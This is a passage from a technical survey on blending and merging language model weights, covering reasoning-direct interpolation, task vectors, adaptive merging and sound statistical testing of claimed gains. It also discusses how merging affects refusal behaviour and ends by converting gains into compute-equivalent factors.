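$$\theta_{\text{blend}} = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{reasoning}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{direct}}$$

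$\lambda$ is the reasoning model's share of the blend. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning* that the developers of the language model Kimi k1.5 averaged a reasoning model and a faster model equally, which corresponds to $\lambda = 0.5$.

Blending changes the compute spent on each answer by changing the number of tokens. The compute per token stays the same because the blend has as many weights as its parents. At two FLOP per weight per token, a model with 4 billion weights uses about $1.8 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP to write 22,800 tokens and $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ to write 17,600. A blend that writes fewer tokens can therefore be worth having even if it is no more accurate than the reasoning model.

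### Between the two parents

In *The Thinking Spectrum*, Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) blended two pairs of Qwen3 models, one pair with 4 billion weights each and the other with 30 billion each. They tested the blends on three mathematics competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the harder HMMT 2025), GPQA science questions and creative writing.

There was reason to expect the merges to fail. The distance between the 4B parents was 7.9% of the length of the direct model's weight vector, and for the 30B parents it was 3.8%, compared with about 0.6% in two successful merges from earlier work. DARE almost destroyed the models' command of language even when it randomly dropped only half of the differences.

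Plain blends worked at every share tested. The contrast with DARE suggests that the direction in which the weights move matters more than how far they move. When DARE drops half of the differences between the two models' weights and doubles the others, every weight differs from the reasoning model's value by exactly the original difference. The result is as far from the reasoning model as the direct model is, but in a random direction, whereas a blend stays on the line between two working models.

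Lan and colleagues present their results as curves. Wu and colleagues tabulated theirs for the same 4B pair, with 64 attempts at each AIME 2025 problem. They also used IFEval, which checks whether answers obey instructions about form, such as a length limit:

| Reasoning share $\lambda$ | AIME 2025 accuracy | AIME tokens | AIME answers with marked reasoning | IFEval accuracy | IFEval tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
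| 0 (direct) | 46.6 | 15,097 | 0% | 83.5 | 1,174 |
| 0.2 | 52.2 | 16,794 | 0% | 79.7 | 4,933 |
| 0.4 | 55.8 | 12,448 | 1.4% | 70.2 | 6,492 |
| 0.5 | 62.5 | 11,189 | 59.6% | 68.8 | 2,932 |
| 0.6 | 71.0 | 12,681 | 100% | 85.9 | 1,445 |
| 0.8 | 80.5 | 17,574 | 99.9% | 86.9 | 1,556 |
| 1 (reasoning) | 80.4 | 22,813 | 99.9% | 86.6 | 2,091 |

"Marked reasoning" means that the answer contains the marker the reasoning model uses to end its reasoning. Accuracy on AIME rises up to the blend at 0.8, but answer length rises, falls below that of both parents, then rises again. On IFEval, the blends at 0.4 and 0.5 do much worse than either parent. Wu and colleagues link this to instructions that limit the length of an answer. A blend that reasons at length without marking where its reasoning ends would break those limits.

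### Why accuracy jumps

Accuracy can change a lot within a narrow range of shares. Lan and colleagues tested shares from 0.60 to 0.70 in steps of 0.01, repeating each experiment 20 times. For the 30B model, most of the gain on AIME 2024 came between 0.60 and 0.63. On AIME 2025 it came between 0.61 and 0.65, and on HMMT 2025 substantial improvement began only around 0.69. The researchers compare this pattern to emergent abilities, which appear suddenly as training compute increases and require more compute for harder tasks.

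A jump like this doesn't require anything sudden inside the network. Suppose that whether an answer uses marked reasoning depends on one early choice between two tokens, and that the gap between their logits grows steadily with $\lambda$. The probability of marked reasoning is then

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-45(\lambda-0.491)}},$$

where we have picked the two constants to fit the table. This gives 1.6% at 0.4, 60% at 0.5 and 99% at 0.6, close to the measured values. A smooth change in the weights is enough to switch nearly every answer from one style to the other.

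Accuracy on harder problems would also improve later if those problems need more correct steps in a row. If the chance of getting each step right rises from 90% to 99%, the chance of getting ten steps right rises from 35% to 90%. For a hundred steps, the chance rises from almost zero to only 37%.

### Blends that beat a parent

In the table, the 0.6 blend is 24 points more accurate than the direct model on AIME 2025 and uses 16% fewer tokens. The reasoning model is harder to beat, but Lan and colleagues report that the 4B blend at 0.8 and the 30B blend at 0.7 were both more accurate than the reasoning models they were made from and used fewer tokens. Wu and colleagues' figures for the 4B blend at 0.8 agree, but their unrounded scores of 80.47% and 80.42% differ by only one correct answer in 1,920 attempts.

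The reduction in output length is much clearer. The 0.8 blend used 23% fewer tokens than the reasoning model on AIME 2025, 26% fewer on IFEval and 8% fewer on GPQA. Its accuracy was 0.3 points higher on IFEval and 0.4 points higher on GPQA. These results support the claim that this blend is as accurate as the reasoning model and takes less compute to run, but not that it reasons better.

The choice of merging method mattered less than the share. Lan and colleagues compared seven methods, including TIES and DARE with only a fifth of the changes dropped, and most gave about the same accuracy for a given length. Wu and colleagues found a clearer advantage for plain blending, but their comparison favours it because they tried five shares for the blend and ran the other methods with settings from earlier work.

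### Does blending retrace the training?

Lan and colleagues suggest that a blend approximates a checkpoint from partway through the training that would turn the direct model into the reasoning model. Reasoning training may keep lengthening answers after accuracy has levelled off, and blending in some of the direct model would undo that last part of the training. This would also explain why blends between the parents rarely break down, since real checkpoints don't either.

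It is more plausible if that training follows a fairly straight path, as several studies have reported for RLVR. But Lan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that Qwen's developers did not produce their reasoning model this way. These pairs therefore have no intermediate checkpoints to compare with the blends.

A fair test would train a direct model to reason, save checkpoints along the way and compare them with blends of the starting and final models. The hypothesis would be less plausible if blends with the same accuracy as a checkpoint wrote answers of very different length, solved different problems or failed in ways that no checkpoint did. The drop on IFEval may be such a failure, because a checkpoint would show it only if training made the model much worse at following instructions before making it better again.

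Another result weakens the case for the hypothesis, because it suggests that blending can work without landing near a real checkpoint. Lan and colleagues also built models by arbitrary rules, such as copying into the direct model only the reasoning model's weights that differed most from its own. These models lie off the straight line, yet their accuracy and output length were close to those of the ordinary blends.

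### Reasoning vectors

Blending needs a reasoning version of the model one wants to improve. Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, tried to transfer reasoning from other models by task arithmetic. They took two public Qwen2.5 models that had learned from the same GSM8K training problems, one by supervised fine-tuning and the other by reinforcement learning with GRPO. They subtracted the first from the second, hoping to cancel the knowledge the two shared, and added the difference to a third model:

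$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{RL}} - \theta_{\text{SFT}})$$

If a weight is 0.50 after fine-tuning and 0.53 after reinforcement learning, then with $\alpha = 1$ a target value of 0.61 becomes 0.64. The targets were Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights. Each cell below gives the accuracy of the original model, then with the vector, then with the vector and the instruction "Think step by step":

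| Test | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.1 → 47.7 → 50.0 | 55.3 → 58.9 → 60.3 |
| HumanEval | 54.9 → 57.1 → 59.2 | 76.8 → 79.3 → 80.5 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 25.6 → 27.1 → 27.2 | 39.6 → 38.1 → 41.3 |
| BigBenchHard | 6.7 → 16.9 → 19.0 | 27.3 → 28.2 → 28.7 |

The paper's headline gains, such as 4.9 points on GSM8K, include the effect of the extra instruction. The original models did not get that instruction, so the middle figure in each cell is a fairer measure of the vector's effect. By that measure, the gains on GSM8K and HumanEval are 2 to 4 points. On BigBenchHard, the small model gained 10 points, but its original score was so low that it may often have failed to give its answer in the expected form.

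All the results come from single runs. The small model's original GSM8K score is 45.1 in one of the paper's tables and 45.7 in another, so differences of half a point mean little.

Zbeeb and colleagues also subtracted the vector from the small model, and GSM8K accuracy fell to 33.4%. They take this as strong evidence that the vector carries reasoning ability. But moving the weights in an arbitrary direction can also lower accuracy. Subtracting a random vector of the same length would show how much of the drop is specific to this vector.

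The two models must have the same architecture and tokenizer (the scheme that splits text into tokens), and they should descend from the same pre-trained model. Both must already be trained, so blending reuses the compute of reinforcement learning but doesn't remove the need for it.

### A separate ratio for each part of the network

Blending every part of the network in the same proportion may be too crude. Each transformer layer has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward module, which processes each token separately. In *GRIP*, Wu and Lin (2026) varied the reasoning model's share in one type of module at a time in the Qwen3-4B pair, keeping all other weights at an equal blend. Mean accuracy on five tests stayed between 69.0% and 72.2% as the share in the attention modules changed. Moving the feed-forward modules from the direct model's weights to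 the reasoning model's raised accuracy from 61.2% to 78.2% and made answers almost three times as long.

GRIP therefore learns 74 ratios: one for each attention and feed-forward module in the 36 layers, one for the final normalisation step and one for the matrix that represents tokens. All of them start at 0.8. The procedure then repeats four steps:

1. Build the blended model from the current ratios.
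2. Have it write 16 answers to each of 32 mathematics problems.
3. Give each wrong answer a reward of 0 and each correct one a reward that is higher for shorter answers. A correct answer of average length earns 0.8, and one that is a standard deviation shorter earns 0.89.
4. Use reinforcement learning to adjust the ratios, leaving both parent models unchanged.

The finished model is still a weighted mean of saved weights, but finding the ratios takes gradient-based optimisation against a reward. The 750 steps took about 42 hours on eight H200 processors, or 336 GPU-hours. That is little compute compared with training a reasoning model, but far more than plain averaging takes.

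| Model | Mean accuracy on five tests | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning parent | 76.0 | 10,856 |
| Direct parent | 58.3 | 3,153 |
| Plain blend, $\lambda = 0.8$ | 75.7 | 9,189 |
| GRIP | 76.5 | 7,930 |

GRIP shortened answers by 27%, compared with 15% for the plain blend. Its accuracy lead over the reasoning parent depends on AIME 2025, where it led by 6.7 points, or two of the 30 problems. On the other four tests, its mean was about one point lower than the parent's, and on LiveCodeBench it solved eight fewer of the 175 programming problems. The ratios were optimised only on mathematics, which may explain the lower programming score.

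The optimisation saves computation overall only if the model is used heavily. It generated 384,000 answers of up to 10,240 tokens each, or at most 3.9 billion tokens. GRIP saves about 1,260 tokens per answer compared with the plain blend, so a service would need to generate up to 3.1 million answers to offset those tokens, and more to offset the gradient computations as well.

A simpler recipe may also compete with GRIP on accuracy. In the feed-forward experiment, ratios of 0.9 for the feed-forward modules and 0.5 for everything else scored 78.2%, compared with GRIP's 76.5% on the same five tests. However, So and colleagues found that setting by looking at the test scores, and they did not select for short answers.

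### Adapting to the question

The best share of the reasoning model in the blend depends on how hard the questions are. In *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2026) blended two 7-billion-weight models equally. On the school math problems of GSM8K, the blend scored 91.9% with 617 tokens per answer, while the reasoning model scored 89.6% with 1,886. On the harder AIME 2024, the blend scored only 20.0%, compared with 43.3% for the reasoning model.

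In *QA-Merging*, Zhong, Qu and colleagues (2026) built one fixed model that adjusts the length of its answers to the question. They sampled 12 answers from each parent to each of 128 questions, then labelled each question with the more accurate parent, or with the one that wrote less if they tied. In the 30% of layers where the parents' internal activity differed most, they adjusted the mixing coefficients to make the merged model's activity resemble the preferred parent's on each question. In the remaining layers, they averaged the parents' weights equally and applied a correction matrix computed directly from a formula.

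For a pair of models with 1.5 billion weights each, this took about 21 minutes. The merged model averaged 44.9% over seven tests, compared with 44.3% for the reasoning parent, and used 70.5% fewer tokens. The method looks much worse for the stronger Qwen3-4B pair, where the merged model used 48.5% fewer tokens but accuracy fell from 79.3% to 76.4%, with a drop of 12.5 points on AIME 2025. The 128 questions came from three of the seven tests, which could inflate the scores on those three. On the other four, the smaller model still gained 1.2 points on average and the larger one lost 3.6.

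Yang and colleagues build a new blend for every question. One version of their method, DAMI, needs no training. It prompts both parent models for an immediate answer and measures each one's confidence from 0 to 1. The reasoning model's share of the blend rises when both have low confidence and when their confidence differs. For example, the formula gives a share of 0.34 if both confidence values are 0.9, and 0.76 if they are 0.5 and 0.8. A second version trains a small model to predict a suitable share for each question.

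On five mathematics tests with the Qwen3-4B pair, they report:

| Method | Mean accuracy | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning parent | 88.2 | – |
| Stopping the reasoning parent early | 90.2 | 13% |
| Fixed blend, $\lambda = 0.7$ | 89.9 | 27% |
| DAMI, from confidence | 90.7 | 40% |
| DAMI, from the trained predictor | 91.6 | 29% |

The fixed blend already provides most of the benefit over the reasoning model alone. Choosing the blend's proportions for each question adds 0.8 to 1.7 points.

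The gains over the reasoning parent may also be overstated, because that model scored unusually low in some papers. On AIME 2025, Yang and colleagues measured it at 71.7% and So and colleagues at 73.3%, while Zhong and colleagues measured 80.3% and Wu and colleagues 80.4%. A limit on answer length could cause this gap, because unfinished answers count as wrong, which hurts the model with the longest answers most. So and colleagues stopped answers at 32,768 tokens. Under such a limit, a blend can gain accuracy just by finishing more of its answers.

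Building a blend for each question adds about 5 seconds, or less than 1 second if both parent models are already in memory, but Yang and colleagues still measured overall speed-ups of 1.46 and 1.86 times on MATH-500. A busy service might gain less, because servers save time by running many users' questions through the same weights together, which is harder when each question has its own blend.

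## How to test whether a gain is real

The nearly nine-point spread in the Qwen3-4B reasoning model's AIME 2025 scores suggests that differences in testing alone can shift scores by more than most of the gains claimed for weight operations. Luck can also inflate a gain, because a developer can build a hundred candidate models in an afternoon and keep whichever scores highest. That model will usually look better than it is.

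A sound test follows these steps:

1. Fix the baseline before looking at any scores. For averaging, this is the single model the developer would otherwise have released. For merging, it is the best parent on each task. Run it with the same prompts, length limit and scoring program as the new model.
2. Choose the coefficients, window and method on a development set. If several single checkpoints could serve as the baseline, use the same set to choose among them.
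3. Report the result on questions that played no part in those choices.
4. Compare the models question by question, and repeat the whole procedure with other random seeds, training runs or stretches of the same run.
5. Test skills that the operation was not meant to change, including some that require long written answers.
6. Test safety behaviour before and after, with both harmful and harmless requests.

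*MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) builds much of this into a benchmark for merging. The researchers fine-tuned eight Llama and Gemma models, with 2 to 9 billion weights, separately for instruction following, mathematics, languages, coding and safety. They tuned the merging methods' scaling factors on substitute tasks and tested how much general knowledge each merge had lost. Their main measure divides the merged model's score in each field by the specialist's score, then averages the results. This average can hide a serious loss. A merge that keeps 100% of the specialists' performance in four fields but 75% in safety still gets 95%.

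### How the baseline changes the verdict

Wang and colleagues compared several baselines with averages made using their QAM coefficients, which imitate step-by-step learning-rate decay. For each of two public models, they built nine averages from three windows and three decay schedules and ran them on 15 tasks, giving 270 results in total.

| Baseline | Comparisons | Average better | Equal | Average worse | Share better |
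|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the window's checkpoints, by task group | 108 | 105 | 0 | 3 | 97% |
| Each checkpoint in the window | 4,500 | 3,808 | 169 | 523 | 85% |
| Latest checkpoint | 270 | 219 | 14 | 37 | 81% |
| Best checkpoint for each task | 270 | 147 | 5 | 118 | 54% |

The latest checkpoint is a reasonable baseline because a developer could have released it. The "best checkpoint for each task" combines scores from different checkpoints, since one may be best at mathematics and another at reading, and a developer can identify them only after seeing the test scores. Wang and colleagues themselves call such maxima retrospective.

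This hindsight baseline also gets harder to beat as the window widens, because it is the highest score from a larger set. For Prelude, the model with 9 billion weights, the averages beat the latest checkpoint in 39 of 45 comparisons at every window length. Against the best checkpoint for each task, they won 27 comparisons with windows of ten or twenty checkpoints and 23 with forty. For SmolLM3, wins over the latest checkpoint fell from 38 to 33 as the window grew from five checkpoints to fifteen, while wins over the best checkpoint fell from 31 to 19.

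Some of the largest losses were on WSC, a two-choice test of what pronouns refer to, with only 104 questions. SmolLM3's latest checkpoint scored 67.3%, while the nine averages scored between 37.5% and 50.0%. Prelude's latest checkpoint scored 36.5%, although another checkpoint in the same window scored 59.6%. Since guessing would give about 50%, these swings probably reflect which answer a model tends to give.

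The single checkpoint with the highest mean score on a development set would be a better baseline than either, because a developer could actually pick and release it. Wang and colleagues also had no decayed run to compare with, and they warn against treating their comparisons as independent. All 270 come from 18 averages of two training runs on the same 15 tasks, so 219 wins are much weaker evidence than they would be in 270 independent comparisons.

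### The WizardMath merge

An often-quoted result from Yu and colleagues is that merging WizardLM-13B, which follows instructions, with WizardMath-13B raised accuracy on GSM8K from 2.2% to 66.3%. The 2.2% is WizardLM's score. WizardMath scored 64.2% before any merging:

| Model | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-13B | 67.2 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 36.6 |
| WizardMath-13B | – | 64.2 | 14.0 | – |
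| Merge, task arithmetic | 67.0 | 66.3 | 13.4 | 28.7 |
| Merge, task arithmetic with DARE | 67.5 | 66.3 | 12.9 | 26.8 |
| Merge, TIES with DARE | 68.7 | 36.2 | 4.6 | 36.6 |

WizardMath already accounted for 62 points of the 64-point rise. The remaining 2 points amount to 28 more correct answers out of 1,319, or 27 with DARE, so DARE's random dropping of changes contributed nothing here.

The last row shows why the weaker parent is a misleading baseline. The TIES merge scored 34 points higher than WizardLM on GSM8K, but 28 points lower than WizardMath, the stronger parent.

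WizardLM's score of 2.2% is suspicious. The model solved more than a third of the HumanEval programming problems, so it probably could do some school mathematics but gave its answers in a form the scoring program didn't recognise.

The task arithmetic merge is still useful because one model now matches WizardLM's score for following instructions and WizardMath's on GSM8K. But it solved only 47 of the HumanEval problems, or 44 with DARE, while WizardLM solved 60.

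The baseline also has to be the exact model that went into the merge. The current edition of *WizardMath* (2023) reports 89.7% on GSM8K for a model with the same Llama 2 base and size (13 billion weights). That model is presumably a later version than the one Yu and colleagues merged. Using it as the baseline would turn a 2-point gain into a 23-point loss.

### How much a score varies by chance

A benchmark contains only a sample of the questions its designers could have asked, and another sample would give a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard way to measure this. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions correctly, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in its score, is

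$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If a model solves 55% of HumanEval's 164 problems, its score has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45 / 164} = 0.039$, or 3.9 points. Its long-run score could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 63%. If we treat two such models as independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of $3.9 \times \sqrt{2} = 5.5$ points. By the usual standard, we can rule out chance only if the difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is about 11 points here.

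Few weight operations gain 11 points. Paired comparison makes smaller gains detectable by using the fact that both models answered the same problems. Many problems are easy for both models or hard for both, and these cancel when we subtract one model's result from the other's. Only the problems on which the models disagree add noise. If the new model alone solves $b$ problems and the old model alone solves $c$, the standard error of the difference is

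$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

For example, the ByteDance team's model with 100 billion weights solved 89 HumanEval problems before averaging and 101 after, a gain of 7.3 points. Those totals could come from very different patterns of answers:

| Solved only after averaging | Solved only before | Standard error | Gain ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
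| 12 | 0 | 2.0 points | 3.6 |
| 26 | 14 | 3.8 points | 1.9 |
| 46 | 34 | 5.4 points | 1.3 |

If averaging fixed twelve problems and broke none, the gain is very unlikely to be luck. In the last row, the two models' results differ on 80 problems, about as many as for two unrelated models with these scores, and pairing doesn't help. A reader can't tell from two totals which row applies, which is a good reason to publish the question-by-question results.

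The same calculation gives an unpaired standard error of 1.9 points for the WizardMath merge's 2.1-point lead over WizardMath. The published scores therefore don't show that the lead is real, though a paired test might.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates data noise, which depends on which questions are in the test, from prediction noise, which arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Averaging several answers to each question reduces only the prediction noise. In an example by Miller, where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, averaging two answers per question cuts the total variance by a third and averaging four cuts it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

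Pairing and repeated answers work best together. For typical pairs of models on HumanEval, Wang estimates that pairing alone lowers the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to 8, and that adding repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Many benchmarks are too small to detect the gains being tested. If two models disagree on 10% of questions, a paired test needs about 7,800 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of one point. HumanEval has only 164 questions, so the true gain would have to be about 7 points to have the same chance of being detected.

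Repeating the test at several points in a run can help distinguish a real gain from noise. Wang compared two training branches that started from the same checkpoint on 500 software-engineering problems. With one answer per problem, the difference between the branches was 1.7 standard errors. When he averaged each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints, it rose to 3.5. A developer could likewise average checkpoints at five points in a run and compare each average with the latest checkpoint at that point. This would show whether the gain is steady within that run, but only a second run can show whether the recipe works more generally.

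A merged model can also score well because of a lucky choice of parent models. Hitit and colleagues gave every merging method the same random subsets of models, so no method could benefit from an easier set.

The usual formula can also understate the standard error. A multilingual mathematics test may have 2,500 questions that are 250 problems, each in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in one language will often fail it in the others. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small, which would make the true errors 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as the reported ones.

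A null test can catch such mistakes. The tester runs one unchanged model through the whole procedure twice and checks that the difference between the two results is no larger than the error bars allow. As *evalci* (2026) points out, when a model samples its answers, two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

### Why the best of ten candidates looks better than it is

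These formulas assume that someone chose the model before seeing its score. If the model was chosen for its high score, part of that score is probably due to luck.

Suppose ten candidates are equally good, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The chance that all ten errors are below $x$ is $\Phi(x)^{10}$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that one error is below $x$. This equals one half at $x = 1.5$, where $\Phi(x) = 0.933$. The winner's score is therefore at least 1.5 points too high half the time, and 1.54 points too high on average. A developer who saw only that score would report a gain even though the winner was no better than the other candidates.

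The excess grows slowly with the size of the search, from 2.5 points for 100 candidates to 3.2 for 1,000. Choosing the best checkpoint for each task inflates scores in the same way. If forty checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would be about 2.2 standard errors too high.

In practice, candidates that answer the same questions share part of their error, and the shared part doesn't affect which one scores highest. If it accounts for three quarters of the variance, the independent part has a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the winner's expected excess is about 0.8 points, which is still as large as many reported gains.

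Testing on new questions removes the bias, because luck on the development set does not carry over to them. But they work only once, because a developer who adjusts the coefficients after seeing the result and then tests on the same questions again is using them as a second development set.

### Damage that a good score can hide

A model's ability to write can break down while its answers to short questions remain good. The equal average of 40 Prelude checkpoints, for example, mostly repeated itself on GSM8K. On one problem, it copied out the first fact 28 times until it reached the length limit. Its median answer was 1,027 characters long, compared with 298 for the average with corrected coefficients, and 83% of its answers had no line breaks. Its accuracy was 11.8% under a lenient scoring rule that accepts a number in any format, but 5.4% under a strict rule. For the corrected average,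 the two rules differed by less than a point.

Tests that don't require the model to write could easily have missed this. Outside mathematics, averaging those 40 checkpoints with uncorrected coefficients worked better than averaging them with corrected coefficients in 7 of 15 comparisons.

Equal averaging over 15 checkpoints also lowered SmolLM3's GSM8K score, but the signs were subtler. The median answer was about the usual length, at 213 characters compared with 221 for the corrected coefficients. Loops were more common, at 9.9% compared with 3.6%, but someone reading only a few answers could still miss them.

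When another model judges the answers, it can also rate longer ones higher even if they are no better, and some of ExPO's gains came from this. Testers should report answer length alongside every win rate and check whether the gain remains after correcting for length. On problems with a checkable answer, they should also report how many answers hit the length limit.

Small tests rarely detect small losses of skill, so "no significant drop" on HumanEval is compatible with a true loss of several points. An equivalence test requires evidence that any loss is acceptably small. The tester sets the largest acceptable loss in advance, such as 1 point, and the new model passes only if the whole confidence interval for its loss is below that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses equivalence tests with limits fixed in advance.

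### Safety behaviour before and after

Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests during fine-tuning, so its refusals depend on the same kind of weight changes that merging shrinks, enlarges or overwrites. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, tested this with two specialists built from a Gemma chat model with 1 billion weights. One had learned to grade the harmfulness of medical requests on a four-level scale, and the other to refuse harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. All figures are percentages:

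| Model | Correct harm grades | Disguised attacks refused | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Grading specialist | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusal specialist | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Plain average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| TIES with DARE | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

The merged models had almost lost the ability to grade harm. Guessing among four grades would score about 25%, so their lower scores probably mean that they often gave no grade. The TIES merges also refused about a quarter of harmless requests. A developer who tested only whether the models refused harmful requests would miss these problems and conclude that safety training had survived the merge.

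The two task vectors were almost perpendicular, so direct opposition doesn't explain the loss. Choudhary and colleagues attribute it to the difference in the vectors' lengths. The refusal specialist had trained on about 262,000 examples and the grading specialist on about 9,000, and the refusal task vector was four to five times as long in each layer. TIES therefore kept the refusal vector's sign in 73.5% of the sign conflicts.

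They then retrained the refusal specialist on only 9,000 examples, which lowered its refusal rate to 77.0%. The plain average now refused 58.8% of attacks and TIES 69.2%, and neither graded harm any better than before. TIES with DARE graded 20.0% of requests correctly but refused only 29.2% of attacks, about as many as the original chat model. The same merging recipe can preserve refusals or remove most of them, depending on how the parents were trained.

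A model that rarely refuses isn't always giving harmful answers. The grading specialist refused almost nothing, presumably because it replied with a grade, and some of the merged model's replies may have been grades too. Testers therefore need to read the replies as well as count refusals. The study also covers only one small model and equal blends, so its percentages may not carry over to larger models.

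When two versions of a model are blended, the result's safety tends to be closer to that of the version with the larger share. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blended instruction-tuned models with 7 and 12 billion weights back towards their base models. Safety scores on ToxiGen, a test for toxic text, fell to around the base models' level of roughly 43% to 60%. Scores on WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge, hardly changed.

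Such a blend could be less safe than the base model, which is already public, although the paper argues that it can't be. A base model is poor at following instructions, and a blend could keep the tuned model's skill at following them while losing some of its refusals. WMDP can't rule this out because it measures a model's knowledge, not whether it refuses harmful requests.

Merging can also restore safety. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) fine-tuned safety-trained chat models for tasks such as medical assistance. Harmful responses increased in all eleven categories tested. Merging each fine-tuned model with its original version reduced them in most categories, by amounts that depended on the merging method and the task.

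Automated tests can miss weakened refusals. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes merged models that began with a refusal and then gave part of the harmful information. A test that checks only for an opening apology would count these answers as safe, and the paper reports that toxicity classifiers often scored them too low to flag them. Testers therefore need to judge the whole answer, and to judge the parent models' answers in the same way so that they know which failures the merge introduced.

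## How to convert a gain into training compute

Published gains from weight operations come in benchmark points, loss, training steps and GPU-hours. These are hard to compare with one another, or with the effect of simply training a bigger model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit. The compute-equivalent gain of a technique is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement without it. Their method has four steps:

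1. Measure the performance of a model trained as efficiently as possible with compute $C$.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute plus the technique.
3. Estimate the compute $C'$ that an ordinary model, also trained efficiently, would need to match the second model.
4. Divide $C'$ by $C$.

### Estimates from 2023 and later

Davidson and colleagues worked from published results and ran no experiments of their own. For example, prompting Google's 62-billion-weight PaLM model to reason step by step improved its GSM8K score more than moving to the 540-billion-weight version did. The larger version took about nine times as much compute to train, so they put the gain from prompting at about nine times the training compute.

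Most of the techniques surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and many were worth more than a 20-fold increase. Fine-tuning, where needed, typically took less than 1% of the pre-training compute. The gains varied widely by task. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, had an estimated gain equivalent to more than 3,900 times the training compute when human judges rated how well it followed them, but no gain on many standard language tests.

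The survey covers five categories of technique: tools, prompts, programs that organise a model's work, ways of choosing among several answers, and better fine-tuning data. None of them is arithmetic on saved weights, so "more than 5" does not estimate the gain from averaging, extrapolation or merging. Some of the techniques also multiply the compute needed for each answer, in one case by 200.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) changed one component of a small language model at a time and measured how much compute it took to reach the same loss. Most changes altered the compute needed by less than a factor of 2, and the choice among common learning-rate schedules made almost no difference. They did not test weight operations, but averaging works largely by reproducing the effect of a schedule, so its gain over a run with a good schedule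 may be similarly small.

A gain can depend on scale. In one comparison, the transformer was worth a factor of 7.9 in training compute over the LSTM, an older type of network, at an easy loss target and 29 at a harder one. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) calls this kind of improvement compute-dependent, because most of the benefit appears only with more compute. A factor measured on a small model may therefore be wrong for a large one.

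### Converting a drop in loss

Researchers usually describe the effect of compute on loss with a scaling law:

$$L(C) = L_\infty + kC^{-a}$$

Here $L_\infty$ is the irreducible loss, which would remain with unlimited compute, and $k$ and $a$ are constants fitted to real training runs. The reducible loss is the rest, $r = kC^{-a}$. If a weight operation lowers the loss by $d$, an ordinary run would have to shrink its reducible loss from $r$ to $r-d$. That requires

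$$\left(\frac{C'}{C}\right)^{-a} = \frac{r-d}{r}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{C'}{C} = \left(\frac{r}{r-d}\right)^{1/a}.$$

With illustrative values of $r = 0.30$, $d = 0.01$ and $a = 0.15$, the factor is $(0.30/0.29)^{6.67}$, or about 1.25. The same drop in loss gives very different factors for other values of $a$:

| Exponent $a$ | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.97 |
| 0.093 | 1.44 |
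| 0.15 | 1.25 |
| 0.30 | 1.12 |

Halving the exponent $a$ squares the compute factor, and the value of $a$ is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues measured 0.093 for their transformers and cite 0.154 from an earlier study that used different data and a different tokenizer. The factor is 1.44 with the first value and 1.25 with the second.

The factor also depends on the irreducible loss, which Gundlach and colleagues set to 1.9 in their experiments. With that value, a model with a total loss of 2.20 would have $r = 0.30$. If the true irreducible loss were 2.0, $r$ would be 0.20 and the factor would rise to 1.41, with $a$ still at 0.15.

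A developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by training one more model with twice the compute. Under the illustrative law, doubling the compute lowers the loss by 0.030. A drop of 0.01 is a third of that, so it is equivalent to a third of a doubling, or a factor of $2^{1/3} = 1.26$ in compute. This only requires the loss to fall steadily between the two runs, so the developer doesn't have to estimate the floor or the exponent.

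Both runs must finish their learning-rate decay, because a scaling law fitted to finished runs applies only to finished runs. If the drop in loss is measured from an undecayed checkpoint, the gain attributed to averaging will include improvement that ordinary decay also provides.

### Why benchmark points convert less reliably

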